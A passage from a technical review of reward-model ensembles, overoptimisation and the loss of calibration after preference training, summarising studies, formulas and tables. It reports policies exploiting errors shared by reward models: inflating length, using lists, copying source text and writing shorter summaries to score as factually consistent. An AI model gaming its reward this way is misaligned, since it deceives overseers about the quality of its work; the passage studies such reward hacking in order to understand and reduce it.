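The worst-case rule also needs the reward models' scores to share the same zero point. Training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble reduces to that one model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores towards zero. The mean does not need this correction to rank the responses to a prompt, because a constant offset shifts all their mean scores equally.

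### Gains measured with a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues ran the first study of whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. They used the gold-model set-up of the 2022 experiment, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters each in most experiments. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

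Relying on a single reward model is risky in this setting. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did, so a developer could not have used validation loss to pick the safe one.

The researchers ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with either clean or noisy (flipped) labels. Taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%).

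Those percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the variance-penalised choice above a single reward model's choice on 58.2% of prompts. For the mean, the figure was 57.8%. By this measure, the three rules were nearly equal, and their advantage over a single reward model was much smaller than a 75% gain suggests.

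With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without notably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, and its policy ended with a clearly lower gold reward. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its peak.

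As the theory predicts, the variance among the ensemble's five scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean with noisy labels, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Four or five members were enough, since the fifth added little in most cases.

The ensembles made sample answers more readable but did not make them accurate. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on one reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The two policies trained with the cautious rules repeated themselves less, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles, when the true distance is about 14 miles.

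Random label flips are also a fairly easy test for an ensemble, because they favour no particular kind of answer. Human labellers can make consistent errors, such as preferring longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn them.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons and got more mixed results. They compared ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds with ensembles whose members shared one pre-trained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. When the largest reward models were used to choose summaries by best-of-n, the summaries chosen by the ensemble with different pre-training seeds beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model.

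The same order held in RLHF. A larger reward model served as the judge, and its score often fell during training against a single reward model. The score fell least often with ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds, and then only when those members were of the smallest size. But this judge had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those comparisons, as the judge, there were more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models can evidently miss some of the same errors.

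The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. Cautious rules did help in the experiments with a gold model. The difference may arise because penalising disagreement is most useful when individual members make large, unrelated errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest something similar for their smallest models, the only ones for which cautious rules did slightly better.

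Some errors survived in every ensemble:

- **Lists.** Policies trained to be helpful put about half of their answers in list form. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had this form, and people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them.
- **Length.** Summaries of Reddit posts roughly doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none nearly as long as these.
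- **Copying.** The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its source also doubled. The human comparisons contained only a slight preference for copying.
- **Missing numbers.** Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones with fewer figures in them. A summary that states less has less to get wrong.

Ensembles of either type brought little improvement on factual consistency. The researchers suspect that the task has a simple solution, short summaries, which every reward model learns to reward.

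These errors explain why disagreement can fail as a warning. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close comparisons and agree too much about examples far from their training data. If they have all learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, they may all extend that trend to summaries twice as long. The variance of their scores then stays low while the policy moves further from anything people judged.

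### How much extra evaluators add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the arithmetic of shared errors. They treat each evaluator's score as the true quality of the response plus an error. Suppose there are J evaluators, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ on average. If the evaluators also share a common zero, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

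expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Here disagreement is the variance among the J scores, the same quantity that the variance penalty uses. The two expressions always add up to σ². If the errors become more alike, the error that survives averaging grows, and the disagreement that could have revealed it shrinks by the same amount. For five evaluators with σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Error left in the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent evaluators |
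|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The last column is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent evaluators equivalent to J evaluators with correlation ρ. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many evaluators are added. In a test with real models from several families, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar evaluators would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

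The estimate of 1.5 is uncertain because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. Random noise in that judge looks like an error that all the evaluators share, which would make the estimate too low. If the judge shares errors with the evaluators, those errors aren't counted and the estimate is too high. Two such judges from different model families ranked answers to open-ended prompts in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

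Shared errors matter more under optimisation than under ordinary averaging, because optimisation selects for responses with large positive errors. If errors are normally distributed, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the error in the evaluators' mean score. With 32 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for each evaluator's error, this limit is 2.63 for one evaluator. It falls to 1.32 for four independent evaluators, but only to 2.15 if shared errors make the four equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

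No rule for combining the scores can detect a fully shared error. Suppose every evaluator gives a response 3.9. Its true quality may be 3.9, or it may be 1.9 and every score 2 points too high. The scores, and any statistic computed from them, are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence of quality. For classification, a set of items with trusted labels can provide that evidence.

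### Cheaper ensembles and their costs

Training five reward models takes about five times as much compute as training one, and every response then needs five scores. This is still far less compute than pre-training a larger model, the alternative Coste and colleagues had in mind. Ensembles with different pre-training seeds lose this advantage because each member needs its own pre-training. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pre-trained models so that others could avoid repeating that step.

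A common way to save computation and storage is to have the reward models share most of their network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) first trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. They then froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten in another 7 hours. Ten full models would have taken about 510 hours to train instead of 58, and about 90 gigabytes to store instead of about 9.

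The ten reward models scored the same response very differently. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the median variance of their scores was above 3 in all four categories. A variance of 4 corresponds to a typical deviation of 2 points, which is enough to turn an even choice between two responses into an 88% preference for one. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied across the models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset.

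The ten reward models share every layer except the last, although Banerjee and colleagues describe them as independently trained. Fitting a last layer to fixed inputs has a single best solution, provided the comparisons contain some contradictions. Ten last layers trained to completion should therefore give nearly the same score gaps on familiar kinds of response. After only half a pass through the data, part of the variance may be left over from their random starting weights. That part is a poor measure of errors in the shared network.

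Their training method uses the variance in a new way. Instead of subtracting it from the reward, they multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance σ² of its scores:

reward − σ² · log(π/π_ref)

The policy can then move more freely towards responses on which the ten models agree. The paper also gives a formula for the best policy, in which a response's probability grows with its reward divided by its variance. The formula cannot be exact, because subtracting 2.5 from every score in the earlier example would make it favour B instead of A, even though the best policy would stay the same.

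The researchers trained the policies with the objective itself, so the experiments do not depend on the formula. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, and judged them with a larger reward model. The average reward was about the same, 0.34 against 0.31, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%.

Some of this safety may simply come from a stronger penalty. The ordinary runs gave the log-ratio a weight of 1. If GPT-2's responses had variances like those on RewardBench, the variance-aware runs typically used a weight of 3 or more and stayed closer to the starting model. Ordinary PPO with a uniformly higher weight would be a fair control.

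*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate how uncertain a reward is without using much compute. Two are ensembles, one with 20 small output networks on a frozen model and one with 8 sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's layers. The third switches off random parts of a DPO-trained model 20 times and measures how much its implicit reward changes. The fourth fits a single linear output layer and calculates the uncertainty of its weights. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the adapters and the random switching needed too much compute to test above 4 billion.

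No method was consistently the best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods with a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. The predicted preference probabilities were reasonably calibrated in the main comparison, with expected calibration errors below 0.1. Larger models were more accurate, but the gains diminished because these models also made confident mistakes.

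This advice is in tension with the finding on pre-training seeds. Starting every ensemble member from the same strong reward model makes each one more accurate, but all of them inherit that model's errors. Both findings can be right, because *RewardUQ* tests uncertainty on a fixed benchmark and not on the unfamiliar responses that a policy produces under optimisation. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of PPO or DPO.

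### Rewards fitted to the split of votes

The ensembles described so far treat disagreement between reward models as a sign of error. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use an ensemble to preserve disagreement among people. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the ensemble's total weight should score A higher. They call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated, and measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

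Each reward model then trains its own policy. One policy might favour A and have a weight of 0.6, while another favours B and has a weight of 0.4. A system that picks one at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities, would return A about 60% of the time, compared with 98% in the earlier single-policy example.

The training method builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model learns to match the vote shares, and each later one learns to match the remaining error. After each step, the method recalculates all the weights. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the number of models. The paper proves that the number of models needed to reach an average error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general unless P = NP.

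Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of up to eight reward models, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets. The votes came from people in three of the datasets and from other models' scores in the fourth. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single one on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

The comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage because it limits a single reward model to answering "A" or "B", so the model's squared error on a 60/40 split cannot fall below 0.16. An ordinary reward model can express that split through the size of the gap between its two scores. The ensemble's real advantage would appear in policies trained with the reward models, but the researchers didn't train any. As a substitute, they had each reward model rank 100 responses to each prompt, and found that the rankings differed.

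Vote shares also don't show which views are held by the same people. If two questions each split people 50/50, the two halves may be made up of the same people both times, or of different people. Many different ensembles can match the same vote shares, so an individual reward model need not represent any real group of people.

### What an ensemble does to a label

None of these six studies measured whether a reward ensemble changes the trained model's accuracy or calibration when it classifies texts. The calibration results in *RewardUQ* concern reward models' predictions of human preferences, and pairwise calibration concerns how reward models rank responses, so neither describes the probabilities the trained model assigns to labels.

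Afrin and Shihab ran the closest test with known answers, using school mathematics problems. They used five evaluators to select from 32 solutions to each problem, all written by a small language model. Selecting by the evaluators' plain mean score gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the single evaluator that had done best beforehand. The worst-case rule, the variance penalty and a weighting based on the correlations between errors all reached 10.8%, a difference from the mean well within the margin of error. The ensemble beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 points, but a perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The test covered only selection, so it does not show what training on the combined score would do.

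Under the formula given earlier, training should shift the log-odds between two labels by the gap in their combined reward divided by β. Suppose three reward models score "toxic" above "harmless" by 0.6, −0.2 and −0.1, the reference model gives both labels 50%, and β = 0.1. Training on the first reward model alone would raise "toxic" to 99.8%. Training on the mean of the three would raise it to only 73%, because the mean gap is 0.1. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of one badly mistaken reward model on the label.

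The cautious rules are much less useful when there are only two possible answers. Suppose each model's scores for the two labels add up to zero, as the centring penalty encourages. The first model, for example, then gives "toxic" 0.3 and "harmless" −0.3. The three models disagree equally about both labels, so the variance penalty lowers both scores by the same amount and the probability of "toxic" is again 73%. The worst-case rule gives "toxic" −0.1 and "harmless" −0.3, and this gap of 0.2 raises the probability of "toxic" to 88%, even though two of the three models score "harmless" higher.

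No rule for combining the scores corrects an error that all the reward models share, and an ensemble may even make it more harmful. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the ensembles made it safe to lower the weight of the KL penalty from 0.2 to 0.01. Suppose every reward model scores the more cautious label 0.02 too high. At a weight of 0.2, this raises the label's log-odds by 0.1, which takes its probability from 50% to 52%. At 0.01, it raises them by 2, which takes the probability from 50% to 88%. Real policies often shift less than this, but a weaker penalty still leaves more room for any bias that the reward models share.

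## Label probabilities before and after alignment

According to the formula for labels, training against a reward can raise a label's probability from 60% to 92% without changing the label. A widely cited pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that label probabilities do become less reliable in practice. On part of MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, ECE rose from 0.007 for the pre-trained GPT-4 to 0.074 for the version trained with PPO. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried.

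The second figure understates GPT-4's overconfidence in its chosen answers because the charts count its confidence in all four options. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 90% and each of the others 3.3%, and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is 20 points too high in the chosen answer and 6.7 points too low in each rejected option. Averaging over all four gives an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the chosen answers alone. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, it was about 15 points overconfident in its chosen answers.

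OpenAI published no details of the training data or method, and the charts show only the model before and after alignment, so readers can't separate the effect of PPO from that of the supervised fine-tuning that normally precedes it.

### A single temperature as a repair

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same effect a year earlier. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), mainly studied pre-trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, because the models avoided that option. A classifier with a catch-all label may therefore be poorly calibrated even before alignment.

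In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a policy trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This adjustment lowers a 95% probability for one of two labels to 76%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

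The formula for labels shows when a single temperature is enough. Suppose the reward gap between two labels is always c times the log-odds that the reference model gives them. Then

policy's log-odds = (1 + c/β) · reference model's log-odds

and a temperature of T = 1 + c/β restores the original probabilities exactly. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 2.5 corresponds to c = 0.15. A 70/30 split then earns the favoured label an extra reward of 0.13, and training moves the split to 89/11. Such a reward is plausible if the reward model tends to prefer the answers that the reference model already thought likely. A fixed bonus for the label "toxic" breaks the pattern, because it raises the log-odds of every item by the same amount instead of stretching them.

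### Confidence in the answer and in the format

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader comparison between Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and two families of chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Five of their seven tasks test knowledge or reasoning. The other two are ordinary classification tasks, which involve labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or non-toxic. They turned every task into multiple-choice questions and gave the models either no worked examples (zero-shot) or up to five (five-shot).

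Averaged over all tasks, every chat model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model it came from. In larger models the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained. Worked examples greatly improved the calibration of the pre-trained models but did little for the chat models.

Only Llama-2-Chat went through RLHF. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Llama on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, without a reward model. Vicuna's overconfidence therefore cannot come directly from optimising a reward, although it may have learned some of it from ChatGPT.

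He and colleagues explain the results by splitting a model's uncertainty in two. Answer uncertainty concerns which option is right. Format uncertainty concerns whether the reply will begin with an option at all, or with something like "Let's think step by step". The probability of an answer is the product of the two:

p(answer) = p(answer | format) · p(format)

Suppose a pre-trained model begins its reply with a letter 30% of the time, and chooses A in 80% of those cases. The raw probability of A is only 24%, so the model looks underconfident. Worked examples show the model what a reply should look like, which raises the 30% to nearly 100% and leaves the 80% about the same. He et al. used the raw probability as their measure of confidence, so their pre-trained models did poorly zero-shot. In some zero-shot tests, the chat model had a lower ECE than the pre-trained model. Dividing the raw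 probability by the total probability of the permitted labels also removes the effect of format, without any examples.

Chat models readily answered with a letter, and worked examples did not correct their overconfidence, which suggests that their uncertainty about the answers had changed. The chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, could also contribute to the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the template's effect on MMLU with newer models. It ran each chat model both with its template and with the plain prompt used for the pre-trained model.

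| Model | ECE, pre-trained | ECE, chat model, plain prompt | ECE, chat model, template | Accuracy, pre-trained → chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% → 74% |

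On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7. The smallest Gemma model was the extreme case, with an ECE of 0.42 at 58% accuracy, as we would expect if it assigned 100% probability to every answer it chose. In each family, the larger model had the lower ECE after post-training.

The template matters more when a model checks its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the chat models a proposed answer and measured the probability they gave the label "true". It averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when the same answer was in the user's. A developer who wants a chat model to review its own labels should therefore put them in the user's turn.

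### What each training stage does

To separate the effects of the training stages, He and colleagues used two sets of publicly released checkpoints. AlpacaFarm starts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama and applies supervised fine-tuning, then PPO. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO.

On zero-shot MMLU questions, AlpacaFarm's confidence rose during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Zephyr's did not change during supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply with DPO. The fine-tuned Mistral, which is Zephyr before DPO, was the only aligned model in the study that kept its original calibration. The preference data for both AlpacaFarm and Zephyr came from general chat and covered little of what MMLU tests, so the extra confidence had carried over from chat to a different kind of task.

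The researchers then reproduced this spread with a toy task. Each prompt lists four lettered words, and the model must give the letter of a specified one. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly 70% of the time. The researchers trained it for 500 steps in six ways, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO to train only the format of the reply, only the choice of letter, or both.

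Training on format alone left confidence and calibration on MMLU close to those of the pre-trained model given worked examples. Every version that trained the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, and DPO on the choice alone had the strongest effect. DPO on format was the most useful combination because it raised accuracy on the toy task to 96% while preserving calibration on MMLU.

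The toy task in this experiment has one correct letter, so the comparisons contained no errors for the policy to exploit. The trained models chose the right letter every time, so near-certainty was appropriate on the task itself. The harm arose because that certainty carried over to harder questions. A chat model can therefore be overconfident even if the preferences it learned from have no flaws.

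### Borrowing the pre-trained model's confidence

A temperature fitted to a handful of labelled examples is unreliable. If the model happens to answer them all correctly, the best fit is a temperature near zero, which makes the model as confident as possible. A single confident mistake raises the fitted temperature sharply.

He and colleagues instead fit the temperature so that the chat model's label probabilities match those of its pre-trained version as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence. If the pre-trained model gives an item 70/30 and the chat model gives it 95/5, a temperature of about 3.5 brings the chat model back to 70/30. They put five examples in all 120 possible orders and compared the two models on the last example in each order, by which point the pre-trained model had seen four worked answers.

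They tested the method on Llama-2-Chat with 70 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the 57 MMLU subjects gives:

| Repair | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 points | – |
| Temperature fitted to five labelled examples | 15.0 points | 23 |
| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | 11.2 points | 15 |
| Temperature fitted to the pre-trained model | 9.6 points | 8 |

The fixed temperature mostly did harm in subjects where the chat model was already fairly well calibrated, such as marketing and jurisprudence. Across the seven tasks, fitting to the pre-trained model was the only method that improved calibration on every one. The fitted temperatures differed widely:

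| Task | What it tests | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxicity | 3.62 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 3.05 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 2.85 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 2.27 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 1.33 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 1.29 |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 1.25 |

This means that a 95% probability from Llama-2-Chat becomes about 69% for toxicity classification but 90% for sentiment classification. The fixed temperature of 2.5 would turn both into 76%, which is too high for toxicity and too low for sentiment.

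The high temperature for toxicity could reflect either sharpening or changed labels. Suppose the pre-trained model gives a comment a 40% chance of being toxic and the chat model gives it 95%. Raising the temperature can lower the 95% only towards 50%, so the best fit for that comment is an infinite temperature. Many such reversals would raise the fitted temperature for the whole task. False-alarm and miss rates would help distinguish sharpening from changed labels, but He and colleagues used accuracy and ECE as their main measures.

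Their repair also needs access to the pre-trained model, whose probabilities it uses as the target. If those probabilities misstate how often comments are toxic, the chat model's will too. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a later, similar method and applies it to models trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm.

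In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary fine-tuning dataset to train a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for every token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. If a label is a single token, even this method cannot change which label the model chooses.

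### Instruction tuning as the main cause

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found instead that instruction tuning caused most of the harm to calibration and that RLHF added almost none. Their base model was also a 7-billion-parameter Llama, which they tested on MMLU, on predicting the next word of ordinary text, and on completing factual statements from Wikipedia.

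The harm to calibration from instruction tuning depended on the data. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, worsened calibration more than conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. The researchers suspect that Alpaca's examples are too similar to each other. Calibration also generally worsened with each further pass through the data. After one pass over the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original Llama, but this gain soon disappeared.

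The RLHF stage began with the model that had made three passes over Alpaca and trained it with PPO for three more. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers from GPT-4 and other models. ECE did not change significantly after RLHF, and it did not grow as training went on.

| | AlpacaFarm (He and colleagues) | Zephyr (He and colleagues) | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Llama 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 7B |
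| Preference training | PPO, human comparisons | DPO | PPO, GPT-4's rankings |
| After instruction tuning | Confidence rose | No change in confidence | ECE rose |
| After preference training | Confidence rose further | Confidence rose sharply | No significant change in ECE |

The instruction-tuning results are compatible, since both studies found an effect on Llama and the effect evidently varies with the data. The studies disagree about PPO on Llama, probably because of the training method. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with low-rank adapters, which save computation by leaving the original parameters frozen. In their own instruction-tuning experiments, models trained with such adapters lost very little calibration, often about 0.001 in ECE per pass. The adapters may therefore explain why they found only a mild effect from PPO. The model they started from had also already lost much of its calibration,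 which left less room for further harm. Resolving the disagreement would require repeating the PPO runs with all parameters trainable, from a well-calibrated starting point.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports the finding on Zephyr with a different test. It compares a model's confidence in the meaning of a free-form answer, however it is worded, with the model's accuracy. Of three related models based on Mistral 7B, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the pre-trained and fine-tuned models were better calibrated.

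The paper attributes this to the loss function. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If answer A is right 70% of the time, a model that gives it 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and a model that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93. DPO's loss is not proper, because it rewards a wider gap between the chosen and the rejected response whether or not the resulting probability is accurate.

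A proper loss preserves calibration only on data similar to the training data, and only if the model does not memorise the training data. This may be why three passes over Alpaca harmed calibration even though the loss was proper. The toy task is consistent with this explanation, since supervised fine-tuning on questions with certain answers made the model certain elsewhere.

### Answers that become uniform

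Sharpening also affects users who cannot see label probabilities and instead ask a model the same question several times. If a model gives a label a probability of 70%, ten runs all return that label only 3% of the time. At 97%, they do so 74% of the time. Unanimous answers can look like strong evidence when they only reflect sharper probabilities.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often such unanimity occurs. Models answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA ten times each at a sampling temperature of 1, and a program grouped answers with similar wording. All ten of Qwen3-14B's answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its pre-trained version. The average number of groups per question was 9.3 for the pre-trained version and 3.6 for Qwen3-14B.

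Uniformity was far less common in other model families, with a share of 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 1.0% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter one. The share also depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's share fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answers rose from 40 tokens to 200. Classifiers give even shorter answers, so uniformity should be common in classification.

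The absolute levels may be unreliable. Liu reports that the share of uniform questions rose from 28% to 55% when the similarity required to group two answers rose from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter requirement should group fewer answers together and lower the share. The difference between the two versions of Qwen is more reliable because both went through the same procedure.

Liu also followed two models through their training stages, and attributes the uniformity mainly to DPO:

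| | Questions with uniform answers | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pre-trained | 0% | 9.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.6 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained | 0% | 9.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 9.0 |
| After DPO and further reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.3 |

The evidence for this attribution is weak. In the Zephyr series, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions out of 200, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the number of groups about as much as DPO did. In the Tulu series, the answers became slightly more varied in the last stage. Qwen's developers have not released a checkpoint between the stages, so nobody can tell which stage caused Qwen's effect, the largest in the study.

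Entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, shows DPO's role more clearly. In the Zephyr series, it fell from 1.18 nats to 1.06 with supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.78 with DPO, so DPO accounts for about 70% of the drop.

When every run gives the same answer to a question, agreement between runs cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. On such questions, the remaining token entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Where a provider reveals token probabilities, they are a better guide to a label's reliability than repeated runs, though a weak one on questions like these.

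### Sharpening or overoptimisation

If overoptimisation had damaged the models' labels, accuracy should have fallen while the reward kept rising. In most of these comparisons, accuracy stayed level or improved. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an average accuracy gain of 3.7 points from post-training, and temperature scaling corrected much of the miscalibration in the earlier studies. Both findings fit sharpening better than overoptimisation. They do not rule out overoptimisation, since accuracy may have peaked during training and then fallen, but remained above that of the pre-trained model.

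The extra confidence could also arise without errors in a reward model. Certainty may spread from easy tasks, as it did in the toy experiment. Another explanation, from *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for a high score also train for confident guessing.

Whether the loss of calibration counts as overoptimisation depends on the gold measure of quality. If that measure includes accurate probabilities, preference training can raise the reward while lowering that part of quality. But in overoptimisation in the strict sense, quality improves before it declines. Nobody has shown that calibration follows this pattern during preference training, and in AlpacaFarm confidence was already rising in the previous stage of training.

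Few of the studies varied the optimisation pressure. Zhu and colleagues tracked calibration over three passes of PPO and saw no trend, but their adapters limited how much the model could change. Kadavath and colleagues' warning about more intensive reinforcement learning remains largely untested for label probabilities.

Researchers could test the formula for labels by training policies at several values of β, rescaling each one, and comparing its labels with trusted ones. If preference training only stretches the log-odds, then T = 1 + c/β, and halving β should raise the required temperature from 2.5 to 4 without changing accuracy. If false alarms or misses increased at low β while the reward kept rising, sharpening alone could not be the cause.

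## Repairing calibration by further fine-tuning

A developer with an overconfident chat model can rescale the model's probabilities or train it further until its probabilities match its accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses further training, starting from the finished chat model because developers often have no access to earlier checkpoints. On four aligned models, the method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. A later test by a team that included four of the same researchers gave much worse results.

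### From preference collapse to overconfident options

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a policy favours the preferred response more often than people do. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, for example, the policy might choose apples 90% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* introduced the term, but uses it only for the extreme case where the policy almost never gives the minority's choice. A policy can exaggerate the majority's preference even when the reward model has learned people's preferences exactly, as in the earlier 60/40 example.

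The remedy in the 2024 paper changes RLHF itself by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. Training then maximises the average of r(x,y) − log π(y|x). The policy that maximises this gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)), so if people split 60/40 between two responses, the policy does too. The researchers kept the KL penalty for text to which the reference model gives low probability, because most possible strings of text are meaningless. With Llama 2 7B, the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, so the match improved but was still far from exact.

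Xiao and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to commit to one of two responses also commits to one of the options A to D on exam questions, whether or not that option is correct. Their four models were overconfident, but the researchers did not measure or vary preference collapse in them. One of the four, Vicuna, was never trained against a reward model, although the paper lists it as an RLHF model, and its ECE was still 14.2%.

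The Tulu 3 models, which Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, provide stronger evidence that preference training is linked to poor calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that their expected calibration error on medical exam questions was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 25.1% after preference training with DPO. It was 25.2% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

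### When calibration costs accuracy

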